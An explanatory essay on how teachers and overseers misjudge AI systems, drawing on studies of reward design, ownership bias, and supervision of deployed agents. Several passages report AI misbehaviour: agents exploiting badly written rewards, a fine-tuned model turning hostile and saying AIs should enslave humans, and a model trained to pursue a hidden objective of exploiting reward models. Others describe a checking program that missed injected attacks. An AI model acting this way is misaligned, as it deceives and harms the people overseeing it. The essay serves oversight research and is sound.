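Suppose Ruth's arm has put 14 products in a row in the right bins. The rule gives 15/16, or 94%. If the arm gets the next one wrong, the estimate falls to 15/17, or 88%, so Ruth should lose only a little confidence. If the arm had sorted only two products before its mistake, the estimate would fall from 3/4 (75%) to 3/5 (60%).

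This rule assumes that the arm's reliability stays the same, which isn't true while it is learning. A mistake this afternoon is stronger evidence about the current version than a mistake from before last night's update, and a long run of successes before the update may now be weak evidence. So Ruth needs to know when the arm last learned something to judge how far her trust should fall. She also has to consider how much harm a mistake would cause, since a 12% chance of misplacing a mug matters less than a 12% chance of dropping a laptop.

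People also spend more time teaching robots that make errors and give them more detailed feedback, according to *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024). If Ruth examines a failed movement to find where it went wrong, she may learn more about the arm than from a successful one. But, as with the misfiled messages, she may then remember failures as more common than they were.

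### Rewards written by trial and error

A teacher who scores a robot's actions can misunderstand what the scores do. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues conclude that people use praise and criticism to communicate what they want, rather than as reinforcement, which makes a learner more or less likely to repeat an action.

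This works with a learner who looks for the teacher's meaning, but it can fail with a program that maximises points. Suppose Ruth gives the arm 1 point when it moves a product closer to the right bin and 0 points when it moves the product away. A person would understand that the product belongs in the bin. But the arm could earn 5 points by putting the product there in five moves, or 10 points by swinging it back and forth for twenty moves.

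Experts make similar mistakes when they write rewards. The standard aim in reinforcement learning is to maximise a total of this kind:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the second, and γ (a number from 0 to 1) sets how much later rewards count. An agent may therefore prefer a mediocre situation in which it can stay for a long time to a good one that it can reach only rarely.

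Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning write rewards for a simple game. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and once thirsty it can't eat until it drinks. The goal is to keep the agent fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Each participant had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and how many points the agent would get for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, and the best ten earned a bonus.

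An expert could have given 1 point for every step on which the agent was fed and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward. But 97% of the experts added other rewards or penalties, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to describe the task correctly. The failures mostly occurred when the food and water were far apart. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards worked in the easiest layouts, but only 14 in the hardest.

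One expert gave the agent 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being fed but thirsty, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best state gets the most points and the worst gets the fewest, but the agent can still earn more by staying hungry beside the water than by walking to distant food. Suppose for simplicity that the agent always becomes thirsty ten steps after leaving the water and that drinking takes no time. If the food is three steps away, the agent walks there (3 × 0.5), eats for seven steps (7 × 1) and walks back thirsty (3 × −0.05), earning 8.35 points in 13 steps, compared with 6.5 for staying by the water. If the food is nine steps away, it has time to eat for only one step and earns 5.05 points in 19 steps, compared with 9.5 for staying.

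| What the agent does | Average points per step | Share of steps on which it is fed |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the water | 0.50 | 0% |
| Goes to food three steps away | 0.64 | 54% |
| Goes to food nine steps away | 0.27 | 5% |

The agent earns the most by fetching the food when it is close, but when the food is far away, the agent earns more by staying at the water and never eating. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern in the real game. During the hour, this expert had even remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent might collect points at the water.

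Most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that points accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. The experts could train an agent and watch it, but the food and water moved to random corners for each new agent. The hardest layouts, with food and water in opposite corners, made up a third of the possibilities, so someone who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing one.

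Trial and error also led some experts to abandon rewards that worked better than the ones they chose. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 experts who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest layouts. They used three standard algorithms to retest every reward these experts had tried. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward did clearly better than the final one with at least one algorithm. The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the algorithm and settings the experts were using.

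The threshold for "clearly better" was fairly low. An earlier reward needed to keep the agent fed for only 20,000 more steps in a million-step test, or two percentage points, and each expert's earlier rewards could meet it with any of three algorithms. Still, some of the differences were large. With one algorithm, an expert's earlier reward kept the agent fed for about 14% of the steps, compared with 0.1% for the same expert's final choice.

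A separate test suggests that the problem is general. The researchers took 107 rewards that the experts had written and ranked them by how well they worked with each of four algorithms. For four of the six pairs of algorithms, the rankings were essentially unrelated, and the strongest correlation was only 0.25, so a reward that worked well with one algorithm did not reliably work well with another.

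Ruth may learn from experience that a 5-point penalty for breakages makes the arm careful, then find that it doesn't when the company retrains the arm with another algorithm. She has learned how the penalty works with one algorithm, so she should test it again after the change. She can catch more basic mistakes before any training by calculating how many points the arm would earn for the most useless behavior she can think of, such as holding a mug safely in the air all day.

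## How teachers misjudge what they have taught

Owen and Ruth can both misjudge the sorter because they lack information about it, but Ruth can also misjudge it because she worked on it. People who built spreadsheets were too sure of formulas they had written, and reward designers fitted their rewards to one algorithm without noticing. A teacher may also grow attached to an AI, mistake influence over it for knowledge of it, or expect a lesson to have effects it doesn't have.

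### Valuing one's own work too highly

People tend to value things more when they have put them together. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, gave 52 students a plain IKEA storage box, either in pieces with instructions or already assembled. Each student then bid for their box. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the box was worth to them. Students who had assembled their box bid $0.78 on average, compared with $0.48 for the others.

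In another experiment, people folded an origami frog or crane and bid $0.23 for it. Other people bid only $0.05 for the same pieces, and $0.27 for pieces by experienced folders. The folders' bids seem to reflect more than harmless sentiment. When the researchers asked 14 more students what the average student would bid for the crane they had just folded, their average guess was $0.21. They seem to have expected strangers to value their work about as much as they did, although strangers in the main experiment had valued such work much less.

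The effect depended on finishing the job. Students who built a small Lego set bid $0.84 for it and $0.42 for the set their partner had built. When both partners built their sets and then took them apart, the bids were $0.43 and $0.29, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, with storage boxes, people who had to stop two steps before the end bid $0.59, while people who finished bid $1.46. If the same is true of AI, Ruth is most likely to overrate the sorter at noon on Friday, when she decides it's ready.

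A box has no hidden behavior, so these bids don't show that Ruth would predict the sorter badly. She could be fond of it and still know how often it fails. To find out, the company could have Ruth and a colleague, Priya, each train a sorter, then show both of them the same number of decisions from each one. Suppose both sorters file 80 messages out of 100 correctly, and the two women give these estimates:

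| | Ruth's estimate | Priya's estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's sorter | 88 | 79 | 80 |
| Priya's sorter | 77 | 87 | 80 |

Ruth rates her own sorter 11 points higher than Priya's, and Priya rates her own 8 points higher than Ruth's. If the company asked only Ruth, it couldn't tell whether she was attached to her sorter or optimistic about sorters in general.

Building a robot can have a similar effect. In *I Am My Robot*, Groom and colleagues (2009) had 56 people assemble a robot and then play a game with that robot or one they believed someone else had assembled. People preferred the personality of the robot they had built and saw more of themselves in it. But assembling a robot's body doesn't change how it makes decisions, and liking its personality is different from expecting it to be right.

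Tarakli's thesis includes an experiment that comes closer to Ruth's situation. Tarakli randomly assigned 143 adults to four groups. One group taught a small humanoid robot to tell circles, squares and triangles apart, by marking its choices right or wrong for about 15 rounds. Another group watched an experimenter teach it, a third only heard that it had gone through training, and the fourth knew nothing about its training. These are their average ratings out of 7:

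| | Taught the robot | Watched | Heard about it | Knew nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had invested themselves in the robot | 3.10 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Felt the robot was theirs | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Felt they knew the robot | 2.30 | 2.46 | 1.90 | 1.93 |
| Trusted its competence | 4.06 | 3.95 | 4.02 | 4.24 |

People who taught the robot felt they had invested more of themselves, but that was the only clear effect of teaching. It had no significant effect on feelings of ownership or trust, and people who watched felt they knew the robot about as well as people who taught it.

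Participants then played a card game in which they used two rules to work out the colors and shapes of hidden cards. The robot gave its own answers but secretly followed a different rule for colors. All four groups were rightly more confident in its answers about shapes than about colors. The gap was 1.7 points among the teachers and 1.5 among people who knew nothing about the training. Tarakli didn't test whether those gaps differed, but such a small difference gives little reason to think that teaching helped people see where the robot was unreliable.

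People who felt more strongly that the robot was theirs trusted it more, but this feeling accounted for only 11% of the variation in their trust in its competence. Something else, such as a general liking for robots, could have caused both the feeling and the trust. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a slight effect of teaching on trust.

Tarakli suggests that the teachers felt little ownership because they had no real choices to make. They followed instructions to teach the robot the correct shapes, a task unrelated to their own goals. Ruth decides which messages to correct and will work with the result on Monday, so she might become more attached to the sorter than the teachers did to the robot.

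### Using an AI more without judging it better

Even a little control can make people much more willing to use an imperfect system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to estimate how high school students had ranked on a math test, using nine facts about each student, and offered a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own estimates or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

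In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its estimates unchanged. When they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half the estimates, 73% did.

The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
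| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so someone who moved every estimate by 2 points in the right direction would reduce the average error to about 15.5 at best. Yet about as many people chose the model when they could adjust its estimates by up to 2 points as when they could adjust them by up to 10. Those who chose it under the 2-point limit changed its estimates by only 1.3 points on average.

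Control also affected what people thought of the model. In the third study, 818 people made ten estimates with a method the researchers had assigned, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. Those who could adjust it also rated its accuracy more favorably relative to their own. This may not be entirely due to control, because the people who couldn't adjust the model made no estimates of their own in the first round and so didn't learn how bad those would have been.

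The extra use of the model was a good thing in these studies, since the model was better than the people. Here is how people did in the second round of the third study, depending on the method they chose:

| Method | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own judgment only | 24.5 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |

Being able to adjust the model's estimates made people more willing to rely on a good model, but it didn't help them recognize when the model was wrong. People who adjusted the estimates freely did worse than those who left them alone. They chose their own method in this round, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but free adjustment also did worse in the first round, when the researchers assigned methods at random. Limited adjustments made no significant difference to accuracy in either round.

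An overseer needs to know which of the AI's decisions are wrong. Suppose the sorter gets 80 of its next 100 decisions right, and Ruth overrules 20 of the 100. When she overrules a wrong decision, she always chooses the right folder. If 15 of the decisions she overrules were wrong, she fixes 15 mistakes and adds 5, so accuracy rises to 90%. If she picks 20 decisions at random, she fixes about 4 mistakes and adds about 16, so accuracy falls to about 68%. She accepts the sorter's answer 80 times in both cases, so counting how often she accepts it would not show the difference.

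Dietvorst and colleagues used a single model, so their studies can't show whether control would make people just as willing to use a much worse one. The company could test this by giving some employees a good sorter and others a poor one, and letting half of each group adjust the sorter's decisions. If being able to adjust the decisions increases use of both sorters equally, control has made people more willing to use a sorter without helping them tell a good one from a bad one.

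The effect also appears when the estimates come from another person. In a further experiment, letting people adjust the estimates by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's estimates from 21% to 41%. Participants in all these studies changed the model's answers, not the model itself. Ruth's corrections change what the sorter does next, so unlike the participants, she has a chance to learn from the results.

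### Crediting controls that do nothing

A teacher may believe that they changed a system when they didn't. *The Illusion of Control*, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), describes an experiment with placebo controls, which appear to adjust something but don't work as labelled. A slider that was supposed to filter a social media feed by popularity shuffled it instead. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often took responsibility themselves.

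A later experiment by a team that included Vaccaro found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues had 762 people browse a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The placebo slider had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale in the original experiment, but the largest difference between any two groups in the new one was equivalent to about 0.13 points.

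Only 64 of the 226 people with the placebo slider used it, and only 80 of the 254 with the working version. People who used the placebo probably felt slightly more in control and, as a result, slightly more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues think this happened because these users expected the slider to improve the feed. Just having a slider, or clicking a button that did almost nothing, didn't noticeably increase satisfaction.

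Part of the original effect may have come from a real benefit. According to Hsu and colleagues, the first experiment showed people only ten posts at a time, so moving even a broken slider let them see more. In the new experiment, they could scroll to see more. Two more experiments with regular Twitter users also found little effect.

Being satisfied with a feed is different from understanding it, but the habit of taking the blame could matter for Ruth. Suppose she tells the sorter to give "refund" more weight, and the next refund request still goes to the wrong folder because the control is broken. She might conclude that she chose the wrong word, look for a better one, and never report the fault.

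The company could test for this on a copy of the sorter by secretly discarding half of her corrections. After each correction, she would try a few messages and say whether it had taken effect. If she says yes to 80% of the corrections that worked and 70% of those the company discarded, her d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.7) = 0.84 − 0.52, or about 0.3. She would barely be able to tell the working corrections from the discarded ones, however satisfied she was with both. Because the test involves deceiving her, the company should get her agreement to a test of this kind beforehand and tell her afterwards which corrections it discarded.

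People who only watch can get the same impression of responsiveness. Tarakli and Di Nuovo (2023), in *User Perception of Teachable Robots*, showed 138 people staged videos of a robot acquiring a skill. Those who saw a teacher mark its actions right or wrong rated it more responsive than those who saw it download a program, although both groups saw the same performance afterwards. If Owen watched a recording of Ruth at work, he might overestimate her influence too.

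### Expecting a large model to learn like a small one

In Ruth's sorter, anyone with the word counts can trace every effect of a correction, even the accidental move of "app" after she corrected "login". But a large language model stores what it learns in billions of numbers that also affect everything else it does, so nobody can yet calculate by hand how a new set of examples will change its answers to unrelated questions.

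Betley and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained the finished model further on new examples. In each of about 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

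The flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the fine-tuned model didn't become hostile in this way. The assistant's answers were the same, but the context no longer made them look malicious.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The list included the actual findings among other plausible ones, and the researchers rated the actual findings as highly surprising. Rating a result as surprising is different from predicting it, and these researchers hadn't trained the model. But they were specialists, and if they had understood how the effects of fine-tuning spread, the result should have seemed likely to at least some of them.

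Someone in Ruth's position could have read all 6,000 examples and still expected only worse code. Her experience with the sorter might make this mistake more likely, because a correction about "login" never made the sorter hostile to customers.

Training that looks close to the goal can also carry over to other situations less than the trainer expects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Claude, the language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Training a model directly on situations like those in a test of its behavior improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to give people advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite a different task.

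Lindsey is more pessimistic about alignment training in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey says that this training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team works at the company that trains Claude, so access to the trainers evidently hasn't solved the problem.

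These results are compatible because different lessons spread by different amounts. People can't yet reliably predict which will spread, so a trainer can expect a lesson to spread more or less than it does.

To see which mistake Ruth makes, a tester has to include cases unlike any she taught. Suppose the company replaces the sorter with a language model that also writes replies, and Ruth fine-tunes it on 500 brief, blunt answers to billing complaints. The tester could ask her to predict how the model will answer a new billing complaint, a report of a fault, and a colleague who wants advice about a difficult customer. If she expects bluntness only about billing but the model is blunt in all three cases, she has underestimated how far the lesson spread. She has overestimated it if she expects bluntness in all three but the model is blunt only about billing. A test of only billing complaints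 would miss both mistakes, because she would predict those answers correctly.

Some of what people learn from small systems may still apply to large ones. The musicians who trained gesture models learned to give varied examples and to test a model on new cases, which is also useful with a large model. But someone training a large model can't be confident that a lesson about one subject will affect only that subject.

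### What training records can reveal

A trainer could reply that outsiders are even worse off. Someone who knows what went into a model has clues about its behavior that nobody could get from talking to it, and may know where to look for trouble even if they can't predict exactly what it will do.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested something close to this claim. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective of doing whatever reward models (programs that score a language model's answers during training) would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Some of the training documents described invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

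Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three could examine the training data and the model's internal workings, and all three found it. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary user would, and failed.

This supports the trainer's claim that inside information is valuable. But the three successful teams had both the training data and access to the model's internals, while the fourth had neither, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each helped. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill or luck.

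More importantly, none of these teams had trained the model. They read its training records as outsiders, much as Owen could read a log of Ruth's corrections. The experiment therefore shows that access to what a trainer knows can be useful, but not that a person has to do the training to benefit from it. Records may even be better than a trainer's memory, since anyone can search thousands of documents for a suspicious phrase without having to remember them.

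Marks and colleagues had also planted the hidden objective on purpose, and some of the documents described the flaws that the model would exploit. In the insecure-code experiment, by contrast, no example mentioned enslaving humans, and searching the data for hostility to people would have found nothing. A reader would have had to guess that code with hidden flaws might teach the model to be malicious in general. Training records may therefore give little warning of a behavior that nobody has thought of, though they can help explain one that someone already suspects.

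The company could test what the experience of training adds by comparing Ruth with two colleagues, one who has read her complete training records and one who has only used the model. All three would predict the model's answers to the same new questions, including some on subjects Ruth never taught. If the reader did as well as Ruth and both beat the user, the advantage would come from knowing what is in the records.

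If Ruth did better than the reader, she might know something the records leave out, such as which examples she rejected or how the model answered halfway through. The company could ask her to write these things down as she works, then check whether a second reader who sees her notes does better than the first.

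## Choosing and preparing the overseer of a deployed agent

Suppose the company replaces its sorter with an agent that reads each message, looks up the customer's account and then issues a refund, reports a fault or closes the account. Somebody has to watch the agent and stop it when it is about to do the wrong thing. Ruth wrote its instructions and has tried them on a few hundred messages. Owen has read about the agent but never changed it. He handled refunds by hand for six years before the company started using it.

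Psychologists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when autopilots were taking over the flying and leaving pilots to watch. They tested whether people controlling a system or people monitoring it noticed sooner when something went wrong.

### Controlling a system before monitoring it

Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, asked 18 students to detect changes in how a cursor responded as it followed a moving target on a screen. In the manual version, the student steered the cursor with a control stick. In the automatic version, a simulated autopilot steered and the student watched. About five times in each 150-second trial, the computer made the cursor harder to control, and the student pressed a trigger on noticing the change. The experiment had two three-day sessions. One group steered first and then watched, another did the reverse, and a third watched in both.

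In the first session, the students who steered detected the changes faster and more accurately than the students who watched. The second session is more relevant to overseers, who mostly watch. Students who had steered first were better at watching than students who were watching for the first time. Familiarity with the equipment doesn't seem to explain this, because the group that watched in both sessions did not improve significantly between them. Watching first gave students who later steered only a small advantage, which was not statistically significant and had disappeared by their second day of testing.

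There were only six students in each group, and the benefit of having steered first only just reached statistical significance.

Steering might help because someone who has just moved the stick knows what the cursor should do next, and can test a suspicion by moving it again. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, add that people who steer can also feel their own hand movements change as they adapt to a fault. But people who are only watching feel nothing through the stick, so that feeling can't be what carried over to the second session. The students must have kept some knowledge of how the cursor normally responds, or of what a change looks like.

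Research on flight found the opposite. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong*, describes an experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility. The autopilot controlled the sideways axis, the up-and-down axis, both or neither. Pilots were slower to notice faults on an axis they were flying themselves, and they missed faults only on those axes. According to Wickens and Kessel, Ephrath attributed this largely to the extra work of flying.

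Gawron also quotes a proposal by Rouse that would reconcile the two results. Rouse proposes that controlling a system helps if it provides clues to a fault and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them, and otherwise just adds work. This is plausible because following a target with a cursor is much easier than landing an aircraft in fog, but the experiments also differed in the kinds of fault they used.

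Other experiments in Gawron's review suggest that people pay less attention to a job once a machine is doing it. In one, people did a flight tracking task and managed fuel while watching for engine malfunctions. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand, but less than 40% when they monitored an automated system doing it. In another, the more reliable an automated system was, the smaller the share of its failures people detected. A more reliable agent may therefore be harder to oversee.

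Kerstholt and Passenier's experiment with 30 students of maritime studies is closer to the choice between Ruth and Owen. Some students had to enter readings from a ship's faulty subsystems before a support program gave its advice. Others used a program that diagnosed the problem without their input. Both programs gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the fully automatic one. When the researchers removed both programs, the students who had entered readings approached problems in a more structured way.

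These results favor giving an overseer hands-on practice before the job starts. They give less support to adding hands-on work during the job. If the company made Owen answer his own queue of customers while he watched the agent, he would be in the same position as Ephrath's pilots.

### How an agent differs from a cursor

In the tracking experiment, the fault was in how the cursor responded, not in the autopilot that steered it, and the students who steered learned about the cursor. For the company's agent, the nearest equivalent to steering is handling refunds, which Owen has done, rather than writing the agent's instructions, which Ruth has done. So the experiment supports choosing someone who has done the agent's job at least as much as choosing someone who shaped the agent.

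The students also knew what to look for. They had practiced with both the normal and the altered cursor, they encountered a change about every 30 seconds, and they learned how they had done after each trial. By contrast, an agent might go for days without a serious mistake and then make one that nobody has seen before. Some mistakes are never discovered. For example, a customer who receives too large a refund has no reason to complain.

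Finally, the cursor responded the same way until the computer altered it, whereas an agent can handle the same message differently on two occasions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running an agent several times on each task:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs on a task in which the agent succeeds. Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time but differ in consistency. The first always succeeds on eight kinds of message out of ten and always fails on the other two, so every term is 1 and its consistency is 1. The second succeeds 80% of the time on every kind, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Ruth could learn in a morning which two kinds of message the first agent fails on, but she couldn't learn to predict when the second will fail, only how often.

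Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. If the company's agent resembles the second one, choosing the right overseer will have a limited benefit, and the agent will also need limits on what it can do without permission.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

Claude Code is a programming agent that by default used to ask its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of it changes with experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

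Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for when they are needed. That may be right, but someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions might rise because automatic approval does. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it. And many interruptions had nothing to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many harmful actions either group let through.

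Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment from later in the year that measures this, though it doesn't break the results down by experience. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project with the agent and approved or refused its actions one by one. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

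The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Those who clicked quickly may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner, which would explain some of the decline. Still, an overseer who approves hundreds of requests a day would probably miss most of the few that matter. Outside the experiment, users approved 97% of requests for a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully, or just change their minds more often about what they want.

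Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second program checks each action. The program blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having a person review those 116 as well would have added little. Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The 89% would be less impressive if the program also blocked many safe commands, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either the program or the testers.

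The company could let a program check routine actions and have its overseer approve only the few with serious consequences, such as closing an account or refunding more than $500. The overseer would then have time to read each case properly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Four candidates

Instead of Ruth or Owen, the company could ask the supplier for one of the agent's developers, or hire a reviewer with no connection to the project.

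| Candidate | Knows | Tends to miss | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at the supplier | How the supplier trained and tested the agent, and where earlier versions failed | What this company's customers mean and what counts as the right outcome for them | A fault makes the supplier's product look bad |
| User who configured the agent (Ruth) | What the instructions were meant to achieve, and how the agent responded to earlier drafts | Gaps that she fills from her own intentions | A fault may be a criticism of her work |
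| Domain expert trained on the agent (Owen) | What should happen in an unusual case | Mistakes that no person would make | He may fear for his job, or want the agent to clear his backlog |
| Independent reviewer | How to test an agent, and how similar ones fail elsewhere | Local details, and anything that happens between reviews | Whoever pays for the review may want a good result |

Some of these entries are common sense rather than research findings. The evidence is strongest that people overlook errors in their own work, as Panko's overconfident spreadsheet builders did, and as did the experts who abandoned better reward functions than the ones they submitted. But neither experiment gave the same work to an outsider, so they don't show that an outsider would have found more of the errors.

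Ruth may also value the agent more because she made it, though the experiments on ownership showed this effect more clearly with boxes and origami than with a robot that people had taught.

Developers' inside knowledge doesn't make them reliable judges of what their product will do. Specialists were surprised when training on insecure code made a language model hostile in general. Outsiders can find faults that developers have missed, as Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did with auto mode. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode's checking program missed 12% of them. After Apollo shared some of the successful attacks and Anthropic strengthened the program, the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the program now caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The results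 on the secret attacks showed that Anthropic had done more than patch the examples it was given.

But an independent reviewer also needs access. The team that could only talk to the model never found its hidden objective. The company should give its reviewer the agent's instructions, its logs and Ruth's notes on earlier drafts.

The evidence for choosing domain experts comes from people using agents rather than overseeing them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the person understood the task, not how well they could program. An accountant who knows exactly how to reconcile accounts could count as an expert without ever having used the programming language.

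| | Novices | People with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so Owen doesn't need to be the company's top expert on refunds. A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

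These figures probably exaggerate the effect of expertise. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, and anyone may look more expert in a session that is going well. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, which removes some differences but doesn't fix this problem. Succeeding at a task is also different from noticing a harmful action. But an overseer does have to recover from trouble, and the novices were much worse at that.

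The company doesn't need one person with all these strengths. On this evidence, Owen is a sensible default for watching the agent day to day, provided he trains on it and can reach Ruth when he isn't sure what an instruction means. Ruth can maintain the instructions. A reviewer who answers to neither of them can write their tests and examine a sample of the agent's decisions, including some that Owen approved. The developer can supply records and warn the company before an update.

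A small company may have only Ruth to oversee the agent. It could still ask a colleague from another team to choose the cases she is tested on, rather than letting her choose them.

### What the rules require

The European Union has written rules about who may oversee a high-risk AI system, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires such a system to be designed so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since a general warning did little to help people who judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions.

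The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. An overseer who notices a dangerous pattern but has to wait three days for a manager's permission to stop the agent would probably lack the necessary authority.

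Article 26 doesn't require the overseer to be independent of the people who set up the system, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Ruth could therefore oversee an agent she had configured.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July, just in time to postpone them. The new dates, as given in Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), are:

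| Type of high-risk system | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| Standalone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also softened a duty that already applies to all providers and deployers, whatever the risk level of their AI systems. They previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy.

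An agent that answers customers and refunds double charges probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that screens job applicants generally would be. Article 26 is still a useful checklist for a company that doesn't have to follow it.

Bank supervisors have gone further on independence. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by objective experts. These experts must know enough to find problems, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The guidance also mentions the conflict of interest that can arise between a model's developers and its validators.

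However, this guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued it in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for not following it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, though they expect banks to set their own suitable controls for it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced a plan to ask banks about their use of these systems, but such a request doesn't create new rules (The Daily Record, 2026).

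The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024. One principle, according to a National Law Review summary, is that independent validation should provide effective challenge to how a bank develops and uses its models. In October 2025, the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) met 21 firms to discuss how the principles apply to AI and machine learning, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025).

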